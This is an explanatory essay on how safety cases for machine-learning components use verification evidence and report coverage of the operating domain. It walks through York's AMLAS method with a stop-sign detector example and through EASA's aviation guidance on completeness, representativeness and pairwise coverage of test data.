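# Verification evidence for machine-learning components in safety cases, and how to report its coverage of the operating environment

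## The safety case for a machine-learning component

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards or regulations require one in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control. The argument holds only for the stated use and environment, so a case for a delivery robot on warehouse floors does not show that the same robot is safe on a wet pavement.

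More and more safety-critical systems contain an ML component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained machine-learning model rather than from rules written by a programmer. An example is the object detector that finds road signs in a car's camera images. Whoever writes the safety case has to decide which test results and proofs count as evidence that the model is safe enough, and show that this evidence covers the rain, glare and dirt expected on the road.

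### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about an object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If the claim is that a detector finds stop signs in fog, and the evidence is a set of scores on foggy images, then the argument is the reason to think those images resemble the fog on the roads where the detector will be used.

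Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is the University of York's method for building the safety case of an ML component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in full. The pattern at the top of every AMLAS safety case is a good first example of an argument in GSN.

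The top element of that diagram is a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. Here the claim is that the ML component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Context boxes beside the goal define its terms by pointing to the documents that describe the environment, the system, the component and the requirements. An assumption box records something the argument takes for granted, here that the engineers responsible for the whole system identified the right requirements. A strategy below the goal shows how it is divided, in this case into the component's development and its deployment. Each part becomes a smaller goal with its own context. A branch ends when a goal is small enough for one piece of evidence, called a solution in GSN, to support it directly. Justification boxes give the reasons for choices made in the argument.

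A neatly diagrammed safety case can still have very little evidence behind it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, complained that a top goal such as "the aircraft is acceptably safe" makes it easy for authors to assume the conclusion and then collect support for it.

### What changes when the software is trained

Conventional software has an established process for getting from requirements to evidence. Engineers write a specification, refine it level by level, and test each module against its part of the specification. The same input gives the same output. According to Lee and colleagues, the safety case then stays largely fixed until the next design change.

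A trained model has no line-by-line specification. Developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, and a training procedure adjusts the model until it reproduces them, so the data set stands in for the specification. Much of the appeal of machine learning is that it can handle tasks for which nobody can write down the rules, such as recognising a stop sign from pixels. But relying on examples is a handicap in safety work, because the events that matter are rare and the data may contain few of them. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, adds that the model's decision process is opaque, which makes hazard analysis very difficult, and that black-box testing can only partly compensate. The lack of a specification remains an open problem, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation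 Models* (2026) lists the shortage of complete formal specifications first among its research challenges.

A failed test is also harder to act on. When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can trace the failure to a line and correct it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that with a model it is hard to know what to change. If the detector does badly in bright sunlight, the developers can gather more sunlit images and train again, but the result is a new model, which may have new errors elsewhere. They can also add the images the model failed on to the training data, but the next model may pass on those images and still fail on similar ones.

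A machine-learning model will always make some errors, so Hawkins and colleagues require the surrounding system to stay acceptably safe when the model is wrong. In one of their examples, a pedestrian detector cannot reach its required accuracy in every frame of video, so the car uses the result that appears in the majority of a series of frames.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) reports a stronger complaint from the safety engineer Philip Koopman that machine learning breaks the V-model because machine learning is probabilistic rather than rigorous. The V-model is the standard scheme that matches each level of specification with a level of tests. Probability alone can hardly be the problem, since safety engineers have long worked with failure rates, and Lee and colleagues grant that traditional safety cases handle probabilistic risk. The harder problem is having an error rate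 without a specification from which to predict where the errors will occur.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given and derives the machine-learning component's requirements from them. Each of its six stages produces part of the safety argument, written in GSN.

1. In safety assurance scoping, engineers work out which system safety requirements fall on the ML component, and in what system and environment it must meet them.
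2. In requirements assurance, they restate those as ML safety requirements, which someone can test a model against, and check that the restatement keeps the original intent.
3. In data management, they specify what the data must contain, then collect it and check it.
4. In model learning, developers train candidate models, test them, and choose one, keeping a log of their reasons.
5. In model verification, people sufficiently independent of the developers check the chosen model against each ML safety requirement, by testing, by mathematical proof or by both.
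6. In model deployment, engineers install the model in the real system, check that the safety requirements still hold there, and arrange to monitor it in use.

The stages loop. A failure in verification can send the team back for more data, or back to the requirements themselves.

Stage 3 produces separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification. Developers build the model from the development data, which includes the training data and what machine learning calls "validation" data, used for tuning rather than for the final check. They try out candidate models on the internal test data. The verification data stays hidden from them and is used only after they have declared the model fit for release. The people who gather it look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keeping it hidden stops developers from fixing the model for individual samples.

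AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment. If a model keeps learning in service, its makers would also have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers likely to be infeasible in most cases. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, does not fit the method directly. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) had to replace the method's three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal account of AMLAS, excludes generative models from its present scope in a footnote. Other researchers have addressed them, for instance in *Safety Case Patterns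 for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers vision-language-action models for driving.

### The stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues explain AMLAS using a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The example is illustrative and has no measured scores, but it shows how to get from a hazard on the road to a number that a tester can check.

A camera sends video frames to the detector. The detector draws a bounding box around each object it finds and then labels each box. An object database combines these results with information from other channels and tracks the objects over time. A decision component reads the database and controls the brakes, accelerator and steering.

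The main hazard is a car that enters a junction at speed because the detector missed the sign. To decide how many misses are tolerable, Paterson and colleagues suggest a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, which yields a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Divide that by the number of stop signs a car passes in 1,000 miles, and the result is a permitted probability of missing any one sign. Since each sign appears in many frames, the camera's frame rate and the rule in the decision component then determine in how many frames the detector has to succeed. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away it must do so. Similar analyses cover false alarms, which can cause rear-end collisions, and misplaced signs, which can make a car on a motorway stop for a sign meant for the exit. The outcome is three requirements on the component:

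- SR1: when a stop sign on the planned path is no more than 80 metres away, the detector finds it, and puts it in the right place, in 95% of frames.
- SR2: the probability that it reports a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The rest of the car has to handle the many errors these figures allow. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 180 frames in that time, and SR1 allows the detector to fail in nine of them. At the same frame rate, SR2 allows almost 18 false stop signs a minute. No car could brake for each one, so the decision component has to wait for several frames to agree. That works well only if errors are scattered, but a branch in front of a sign, or a poster that looks like a sign, will cause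 errors in consecutive frames.

### From frame rates to average precision

Stage 2 restates the three requirements in terms that suit a model. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision (mAP), a common score for object detectors, and write the performance requirement MLR1: the mAP in detecting a stop sign shall be no less than 0.90.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely the detector's box matches the box that a human labeller drew around the same sign. It is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Two equal squares, one shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, have an IoU of 0.67. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5.

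Precision is then the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. The detector attaches a confidence to every report, and engineers choose a cut-off below which reports do not count. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that results,

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

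where $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$. "Mean" refers to averaging over classes of object. With stop signs as the only class, mean average precision and average precision are the same number.

Paterson and colleagues describe mAP as a weighted assessment of SR1, SR2 and SR3 together, but nobody can recover the three separate results from the combined score. For example, a detector might never raise a false alarm but miss one sign in ten even at the lowest cut-off. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and zero beyond, so its average precision is 0.90, which meets MLR1. But if each test frame shows one sign within 80 metres, the detector finds the sign in only 90% of frames and fails SR1.

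A detector that finds every sign and makes one false report for every nine correct ones, whatever the cut-off, would also have an average precision of 0.90. Whether it meets SR2 depends on how often signs appear, because precision compares false reports with correct reports, while SR2 compares them with frames. If every frame in the test set contains a sign, the detector gives a false report in about 11% of frames, far over the limit. If one frame in a hundred contains a sign, it gives a false report in about 0.1% of frames, well within the limit. Average precision also sums over all cut-offs, whereas the car will run at only one.

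SR3 limits position error in metres, but IoU is calculated from boxes measured in pixels. The same stop sign seen from 80 metres and from 81.2 metres differs in apparent width by about 1.5%, so the two boxes would have an IoU of about 0.97. If the car judges distance from the size of the box, an IoU limit of 0.5 will allow errors far larger than 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues recognise that the step from metres to pixels needs support. They propose to calculate distances from the development video and show that an IoU bad enough to violate the mAP limit also violates SR3. As worded, this is less useful than the converse, because a safety engineer needs to know that position errors beyond 1.2 metres cause a failure of MLR1.

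AMLAS has a place for the missing reasoning in its stage 2 pattern, which contains a justification for the translation and a claim that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the original ones. Engineers support this claim by expert review or by simulating a system that meets the ML safety requirements. The 2021 guidance also warns against relying on a single measure. The simplest fix is to measure recall within 80 metres and false reports per frame directly, at the cut-off the car will use, and to report them alongside the mAP. Paterson and colleagues come close to this in stage 4, where they compare candidate models on SR1 and SR2 before choosing one.

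### The conditions in which the score must hold

A score of 0.90 on clear days is of limited use for a car that also drives in fog, so AMLAS always calls for robustness requirements as well as performance requirements. Robustness requirements refer to the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions in which a system or component is designed to work. A dimension of variability is a feature of the operating environment that varies and can affect the model, such as rain. A condition is one value or range of that dimension, such as heavy rain. The detector's robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the mean average precision in MLR1 shall hold over the following dimensions.

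| Dimension of variability | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

Paterson and colleagues offer these as potential features, which domain experts would help to settle, and ask for a justification that the set is sufficient. That justification would need to explain why the set omits snow, and why it omits camera faults even though Hawkins and colleagues count sensor failure among the things that robustness covers. No rainfall rate separates low rain from medium, so two people could also sort the same image differently.

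MLR2 is also unclear about whether 0.90 must hold only as each condition varies alone, or also when conditions combine, such as heavy rain and low sun on a damaged sign. The matching data requirement suggests the stricter reading, since it calls for samples of each viable combination.

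## What AMLAS accepts as verification evidence

In stage 5, a separate team must test whether the stop-sign detector meets MLR1 and MLR2 on the hidden verification data, and present the findings as an argument that others can check.

### Inputs, activities and outputs

The verification team starts with the ML safety requirements, the verification data, the chosen model and a blank argument pattern in GSN. Hawkins and colleagues have the team verify the model and then fill in the pattern.

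To verify by testing, the team runs the model on the verification data and compares its outputs with the labels. For MLR1 it would calculate the mean average precision over the verification images. For MLR2 it would also group the images by rain, fog, glare and the other dimensions of variability, and score each group. To verify by proof, the team shows mathematically that the model has a precisely stated property for every input in some range. If the property does not hold, the proof techniques usually produce a counterexample. A few properties need human judges. For instance, the team could check that a retinal diagnosis system produces readable maps of the eye by showing clinicians the maps without the diagnosis.

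Tests do not always show the full extent of a component's unsafe regions. Hawkins and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance. A team tests it at evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation, and finds it safe at all but three separate points. The team cannot tell from these results how far the unsafe region around each point extends, so it may have to gather more data there.

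The first activity yields two documents. The verification results give the outcome for each requirement. The verification log records which tests the team ran, why, and with what bounds and parameters. It also records how the team kept the verification data from the developers. If the team used proofs, the log lists the techniques and explains how the proven properties relate to real-world features such as rain. The second activity yields the verification argument, which is the argument pattern filled in with the detector's details.

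### What is required and what is recommended

Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" for the required elements of AMLAS and include notes and examples only to clarify. The whole document is guidance, so a team must meet these requirements only if it claims to follow AMLAS or if a customer or regulator insists that it does.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should"), or only in a note |
|---|---|---|
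| Amount of verification | Carry out at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement | Examine boundary cases and known problem cases |
| Independence | Keep verification sufficiently independent of development | Match the degree of independence to the criticality of the model |
| Hidden data | Log the measures that kept the data from the developers | Keep the data from the developers |
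| Coverage | Provide comprehensive evidence that clearly demonstrates coverage of the relevant dimensions of variability and their combinations | Evaluate how complete the tests are over those dimensions |
| Reporting | Record the results for each requirement | Report in terms that are meaningful to the safety engineer |
| Proofs | Use properties that sufficiently represent the requirement, document why they do, and demonstrate that the formal model is valid | List the techniques and the reasons for using them |

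One activity per requirement is a low minimum. A single scoring run on a few hundred images would satisfy it for MLR2, even if none of the images showed fog. The coverage rule is much more demanding, because it extends to combinations of conditions.

Under AMLAS, a team "should", but does not have to, report test results in terms that are meaningful to the safety engineer. A team could therefore meet every "shall" about testing and still provide scores that nobody can connect to a specific failure, such as missing a sign at a junction. The rules for proofs are stricter because the team must justify in writing that the formal property represents the requirement in the real operating environment.

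The wording of AMLAS is in places too loose to support fine distinctions. Taken literally, it requires the team to log how it hid the verification data, but only advises hiding the data, in a note. However, Hawkins and colleagues call hiding the data "imperative" in their account of stage 3, and if the log recorded a leak, the team could not claim independence anyway.

### Independence from the developers

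Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for more critical models, but they do not say how much is enough for each level of criticality. They mention separating the data, for example by taking the development and verification sets from different hospitals, and using separate teams or organisations. For the detector, setting aside some of the developers' recorded drives would give weak independence. Having another company record new drives in other towns, and never showing the developers the images, would give much stronger independence.

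The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be disjoint from the data used for learning. Using different images is not enough by itself, because consecutive frames of video at 30 frames a second are almost identical. A team could put the odd-numbered frames in the development data and the even-numbered frames in the verification data, so that no image appeared in both, and still measure little more than the model's performance on its training data. Splitting the data by drive or by location avoids this.

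### The argument, claim by claim

The argument for stage 2 ends with a claim that the model meets a particular ML safety requirement. The stage 5 pattern starts from that claim, G5.1, so the team fills in the pattern once for each requirement, MLR1 and MLR2. Below G5.1, the argument divides into a testing branch, headed by G5.3, and a proof branch, headed by G5.4. G5.2, alongside them, covers independence and applies to both.

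| Claim | What it states | Example of what would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| G5.1 | The model meets the ML safety requirement | G5.2 fails, or neither branch holds |
| G5.2 | Verification was independent of development | The log does not show who had access to the images |
| G5.3 | The model meets the requirement on the test data | G5.5, G5.6 or G5.9 fails |
| G5.5 | The test results show that the model meets the requirement | The score in heavy fog is 0.84 |
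| G5.6 | The test platform sufficiently represents the operational platform | The team tested on a workstation, but the car runs a compressed model |
| G5.9 | The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement | The data contain no damaged signs |
| G5.4 | Formal verification shows that the model has the stated properties | G5.7 or G5.8 fails |
| G5.7 | The proof results establish those properties | The proof software runs out of time on some images |
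| G5.8 | The formal model sufficiently represents the ML model and its environment | The proof treats fog as a uniform grey layer, while real fog hides distant objects more |

A good test score supports only G5.5, and only if it measures what the requirement specifies. Paterson and colleagues want to show that the detector is at least as good as a highly competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. This is a reasonable aim, but meeting it would not establish MLR2, which sets a fixed score of 0.90. In fog thick enough for good drivers to miss signs, the detector could match them and still score below 0.90.

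G5.9 concerns whether the images were the right ones to test the "intent" of a requirement. Suppose that every stop sign in the verification data is within 20 metres of the camera. The detector might still score 0.95 in every condition that MLR2 names, because distance is not one of MLR2's dimensions. But MLR1 exists to support SR1, which concerns signs up to 80 metres away, so the data would not test the intent of MLR1.

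The platform matters because the model in the car may differ from the one the team tested. In the stop-sign example, the developers build the detector with the TensorFlow software library, but the car's computer needs the lighter TensorFlow Lite, which stores the model's weights at lower precision and so may make the model less accurate. Hawkins and colleagues include the platform claim in the pattern but don't develop it, so the safety case author has to find support elsewhere. Paterson and colleagues provide some in stage 6, where they rerun the verification on the deployment hardware.

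In the proof branch, a team can correctly prove a property that doesn't match the requirement. G5.4 therefore carries a justification, J5.2, that the formal property sufficiently represents the requirement. For example, if the proof shows that the output stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06, the team has to explain in J5.2 what this means for a sign in the rain. Proof techniques also usually work on a mathematical description of the model and its surroundings, and a simplification in that description can make the result untrue of the real detector. G5.8 addresses this problem, and AMLAS leaves that claim undeveloped too.

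If G5.2 fails, G5.1 fails too, however good the scores and proofs are. If G5.6 fails, the testing branch fails, but the pattern allows G5.1 to rest on either branch alone. Another justification, J5.1, has to defend the choice of approach. Proof alone would be very hard to defend for the detector, because a proof about small changes to particular images cannot establish a mean average precision over all the roads where the car will drive. The team therefore needs the testing branch, and a proof can add to that branch but cannot make up for a failure in it. The pattern also allows other approaches, such as the clinicians' review, as long as the team supplies an argument and evidence for them.

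### Three properties of useful results

York researchers Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) ask for verification results that are comprehensive, contextually relevant and comprehensible. Their survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, became the starting point for AMLAS.

Comprehensive results cover all the requirements and all the operating conditions of the intended use. They also check the properties that earlier stages were supposed to ensure, such as the completeness of the training data. A mean average precision of 0.94, even on 10,000 images, is not comprehensive evidence if none of the images shows a damaged sign.

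Contextual relevance means that the tests and proofs correspond to the system's real surroundings. Ashmore and colleagues point out that for a self-driving car, robustness to changes in image contrast means less than robustness to changes in the weather. A report that the detector keeps its score when testers reduce the contrast by a fifth would therefore lack contextual relevance. Fog reduces contrast more for distant objects than for near ones, so a safety engineer could not work out from the report how thick the fog can get before the detector misses a sign at 80 metres. Measurements linking contrast to visibility could make the same test useful.

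Comprehensible results let readers see what the verification guarantees, what it assumes and where its limits are. When the model fails a requirement, the results should also contain enough information for someone to correct the cause. A list of 400 image files in which the detector missed the sign does not contain enough. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a more useful finding, that a model does not identify white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads. A developer who reads this knows which images to collect next. Researchers can obtain such findings by tabulating failures by features such as car model, surroundings and brightness, then looking for what the failures share.

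But developers who receive useful results also learn something about the verification data, which should stay hidden from them under AMLAS. If they learn that the detector fails on half-covered signs in fog, they can collect many more such images, which is the intended improvement. The verification team can report the conditions in which the model failed but withhold the images, so that developers don't fix the next model for those images alone. The team can then gather fresh samples of those conditions before testing again. This adds work each time the process loops back, and the log should record how much the team told the developers.

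Ashmore and colleagues found that most methods available in 2019 aimed at comprehensiveness and that the other two properties, contextual relevance and comprehensibility, were poorly supported. AMLAS has a similar emphasis in its rules for test results, which use "shall" for comprehensive evidence but "should" for meaningful reporting.

### Comprehensive evidence from incomplete data

The same six researchers wrote the 2021 guidance and the 2025 journal paper, but the two seem inconsistent about coverage. The 2021 guidance requires comprehensive evidence with clear coverage of the relevant dimensions and their combinations. The 2025 paper's account of stage 5 does not repeat this requirement. Paterson and colleagues write there that verification data, unlike development data, need not be balanced or complete, and will tend to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems.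 They also think complete coverage is unlikely to be possible for most real-world systems.

The difference matters in practice because AMLAS is still in use. In August 2026 teams could download it from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), also relies on it. The July 2026 revision changed SACE's own verification stage but still leaves ML components to AMLAS.

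The 2021 guidance already contained much of what the 2025 paper concedes. One of its examples is a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obscuration, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues say that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, and advise the team to show which areas are incomplete and why this is not a problem. They also advise verification teams to concentrate on challenging conditions, such as a car using its high beam in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and a vehicle approaching on the wrong side. These remarks appeared in an example and a note about data, well away from the binding rule on evidence.

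The remaining disagreement depends on what it means to demonstrate coverage. If it means testing every relevant combination, the 2021 rule requires something its authors think most systems cannot achieve. If it means showing which combinations the tests cover and miss, and arguing that the gaps are acceptable, the two texts are compatible. The second reading is better because it fits how Hawkins and colleagues treat gaps in the data. But it is far less protective than the word "comprehensive" suggests, because a team can satisfy it by leaving many combinations untested and explaining the gaps persuasively.

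Even on this reading, one inconsistency remains. In the 2025 account of stage 3, the argument includes claims that all three data sets, including the verification data, are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. The detector's data requirement DR5 also calls for samples of each viable combination, with no exception for the verification data. A team that followed the paper's advice for stage 5 could therefore violate its own data requirements from stage 3. The simplest remedy is to write separate requirements for the verification data, covering accuracy, relevance, the hard cases to include and the minimum spread over ordinary cases.

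### What the data justification has to show

If the data are incomplete by design, the argument depends mostly on G5.9, the claim that the test data are sufficient. In 2021 the verification log supported this claim. In the 2025 diagrams the same document is labelled a "verification data justification", although Paterson and colleagues still call it a log in the text. The new name is better because supporting G5.9 requires reasons why the testing was sufficient, not just a list of what the team tested.

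Some of those reasons have to address the combinations that were not tested. In the road-sign example, the missing combination is a half-covered 40 mph sign in light rain, early in the morning. The team might argue that the model did well on the same sign in heavier rain and at noon, so it would probably do well here too. This assumes that performance changes gradually from one condition to the next. The stopping-distance network, which failed at three isolated points in a range where it was otherwise safe, shows that this assumption can be false. The argument is stronger if the team has set aside some combinations it tested, predicted their scores from neighbouring combinations, and found the predictions accurate.

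A team also needs to justify its choice of hard cases. For the detector, Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of the ranges and images with combinations that experts know to be difficult for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. These choices are sensible, but a model can also fail on images that people find easy, and a team that searched only where people struggle would miss those failures. Hard cases should therefore supplement a broad sample of ordinary conditions.

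Over-representing hard cases also changes what an average score means. Suppose the detector finds the sign in 98% of ordinary frames and 80% of hard ones, and 5% of the relevant frames on the road are hard. On the road it would find the sign in about 97% of frames, above the 95% that SR1 requires. If half the verification frames were hard, it would score only 89% and appear to fail. Neither average shows that the detector misses the sign in one hard frame in five, which could be the most important fact for the engineers who design the rest of the car. The team should report ordinary and hard conditions separately. If it also wants a figure for the road as a whole, it has to weight the scores by how often each condition occurs there.

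AMLAS has no threshold for judging whether a data justification is good enough. Ashmore and colleagues thought in 2019 that nobody could set one for coverage, because the practical benefit of reaching any particular level had not been demonstrated. Six years later, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective as an open problem. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same justification for the stop-sign detector and disagree about G5.9, with no rule in AMLAS to settle the disagreement.

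## What aviation and automotive rules ask for

AMLAS is a general method, but a company that puts an ML component into an aircraft or a car must also satisfy that industry's regulators. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems yet. The aviation texts are therefore guidance, proposals and drafts. Road vehicles have voluntary standards and some binding law, but the law mostly covers the whole vehicle rather than the model inside it.

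### EASA's concept paper

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the most detailed aviation text, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024 as the second issue of its AI concept paper. It is not law. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that cooperate with people or act under their oversight (Level 2). EASA sets objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval, and for many of these objectives describes "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods it expects to accept. It does not yet accept models that keep learning in service.

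EASA uses the term operational design domain (ODD) more narrowly than car makers do. Werner and colleagues explain that EASA calls the operating conditions of the whole system its "operational domain" and uses "ODD" only for the operating conditions of the part that contains the model. The model's ODD is more detailed and includes the ranges and distributions of the operating parameters. For the stop-sign car, the operational domain would include road types and speeds. The detector's ODD might add the sign's width in pixels and the amount of image blur.

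### Complete and representative test data

Two objectives concern data quality. Under DM-07, the applicant checks the data throughout development. Under DM-08, once the finished model has passed verification, the applicant confirms that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. The means of compliance for DM-08 include test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

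To check completeness, EASA suggests cutting the range of each operating parameter into intervals. This divides the ODD into boxes, which EASA calls hypercubes, and the applicant counts the data points in each box. The six dimensions of variability in MLR2 would give the stop-sign detector 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 boxes. If the team had 10,000 verification images and spread them evenly, each box would hold about six. Images from ordinary driving would be spread much less evenly, with thousands in clear daylight and none in many of the boxes for fog. EASA does not say how many data points a box needs or how finely to cut the parameters.

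Representativeness means the data follow the same distribution as the conditions in use. EASA describes this as sampling the input space independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". The phrase is confusing because a uniform sample would contain as much heavy fog as clear weather. Presumably the words in brackets take priority.

For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the distribution in the data with the expected one. It wants applicants to set the requirements for these tests beforehand, so that nobody picks the test that gives the best result. But data can pass such tests on each parameter separately and still lack important combinations. Suppose 10% of the relevant frames on the road are foggy, 30% are dark, and half of the foggy frames are dark. A test set with the same percentages of foggy and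 dark frames, but with all its fog in daylight, would match the road on both parameters and contain no frames that are both foggy and dark.

EASA also warns that such parameters may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. As an alternative, it describes a discriminator, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended operating conditions. This probability must be high for data from those conditions and low for other data. The discriminator is easy to check because it needs no labelled images. However, the team still needs some data that it already knows to be representative, so the problem remains for that smaller data set.

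Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If a damaged sign in heavy fog appears in one frame out of 100,000, a representative set of 10,000 frames will probably contain none. Adding such frames makes the set more complete but less representative. EASA wants both properties in the training, validation and test sets and does not say which should take priority. The 2025 account of AMLAS avoids the conflict by allowing verification data to over-represent hard cases. An applicant under EASA's guidance could instead add a supplementary test set for rare combinations.

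In DM-07, independence mainly concerns the data. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets, and EASA expects stricter requirements for more critical applications. Like York's rule on disjoint data, this still allows neighbouring video frames to be placed in different sets. EASA is firmer about reusing a test set. If developers change the data or the training after a poor test result, they may need a new independent test set. Another objective, QA-01, calls for quality assurance with the required level of independence.

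### Performance over every pair of parameters

Under Objective LM-16, which concerns the tests, the applicant should confirm that verification of the trained model is complete. The means of compliance include evaluating the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" and covering the whole ODD when showing that the model is stable. Objective IMP-12 repeats the rule about pairs for the finished component.

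The rule about pairs has two possible readings. The detector's six dimensions of variability make 15 pairs, such as rain with ambient light. On the weaker reading, the team would need some results for each pair in which both dimensions varied. On the stronger one, it would need results for each of the 183 pairs of conditions, such as heavy rain in the dark. The stronger reading makes more sense, because a team could satisfy the weaker one without testing heavy rain in the dark.

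Even 183 pairs are far fewer than the 1,728 full combinations. For example, the test images could include heavy rain in the dark, damaged signs in the dark and damaged signs in heavy rain, but no damaged sign in heavy rain in the dark. The rule requires the applicant to evaluate performance on each pair but sets no minimum score for a pair, so the applicant has to set one in its own requirements.

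EASA requires wider coverage for stability than for performance. A stable model gives much the same output when its input changes slightly, for instance because of sensor noise. A detector that misses a sign in fog is still stable if it also misses the sign after someone adds noise to the image. Testing stability across the whole ODD therefore cannot make up for combinations of conditions missing from the performance tests.

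Researchers at the German Aerospace Center interpret these objectives more strictly. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say that EASA mandates complete coverage of the ODD and requires evidence that no safety gaps remain. They have developed a method for meeting that demand, but note that EASA has not determined how an applicant should demonstrate the "necessary level" of completeness. EASA's wording is weaker than their interpretation, since it calls for a necessary level of completeness rather than a total one, and for pairs where performance is concerned. The rule about pairs is also only a means of compliance, so an applicant could propose another way to show that verification is complete.

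### Bounds on performance in use

EASA also asks for evidence about untested inputs. Objective LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. Its test cases include those at the edges of the ODD (EASA's examples for cameras are snow and fog), those outside the ODD, and adversarial cases that might disrupt the model but are not mentioned in any requirement. Objective LM-04 calls for a quantified "generalisation bound", a limit on the difference between the model's error during development and its error in operation.

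EASA gives a classical bound as an example. With $N$ training examples, the difference $G$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the family of models, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. More flexible models have a larger $d$ and need more data for the same guarantee.

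For neural networks the guarantee is usually too weak to use. Suppose $d$ is one million, the developers have ten million training images and $\delta$ is 0.05. The bound is then about 0.55, so a model that fails on 2% of its training images could fail on up to 57% of images in use. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require about 3.5 billion images. EASA acknowledges that large models often need an unreasonable amount of data, and for now it points to bounds calculated from a large test set, which do not depend on the complexity of the model.

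All these bounds assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the operational inputs. If the test set has no fog at night, a bound calculated from it gives no assurance about fog at night. The applicant can therefore use the bound only if the examples are representative.

### What ForMuLA and MLEAP add

EASA has tried to fill in the missing detail through joint projects. In 2023, it published the report of one, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. According to Stefani and colleagues, ForMuLA checks completeness by dividing the ODD into subspaces "at a required granularity" and verifying that each contains enough examples. It supports this check with planned sampling, including Latin hypercube sampling. To draw ten samples this way, an engineer divides each parameter's range into ten intervals and arranges the samples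 so that every interval contains exactly one. With two parameters, this covers all twenty intervals but only ten of the hundred combinations.

ForMuLA does not specify the granularity. In its case study, the check used two categorical parameters, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and the project team judged the result by looking at a plot of the distribution. That can work for two parameters, but nobody could reliably inspect the detector's 1,728 combinations that way.

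The other project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), tested many more methods. Airbus Protect, the French test laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out for EASA over two years, finishing in May 2024. The final summary, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, drawing on more than 80 references. The project team tried the promising methods on small data sets, then larger ones, and finally three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

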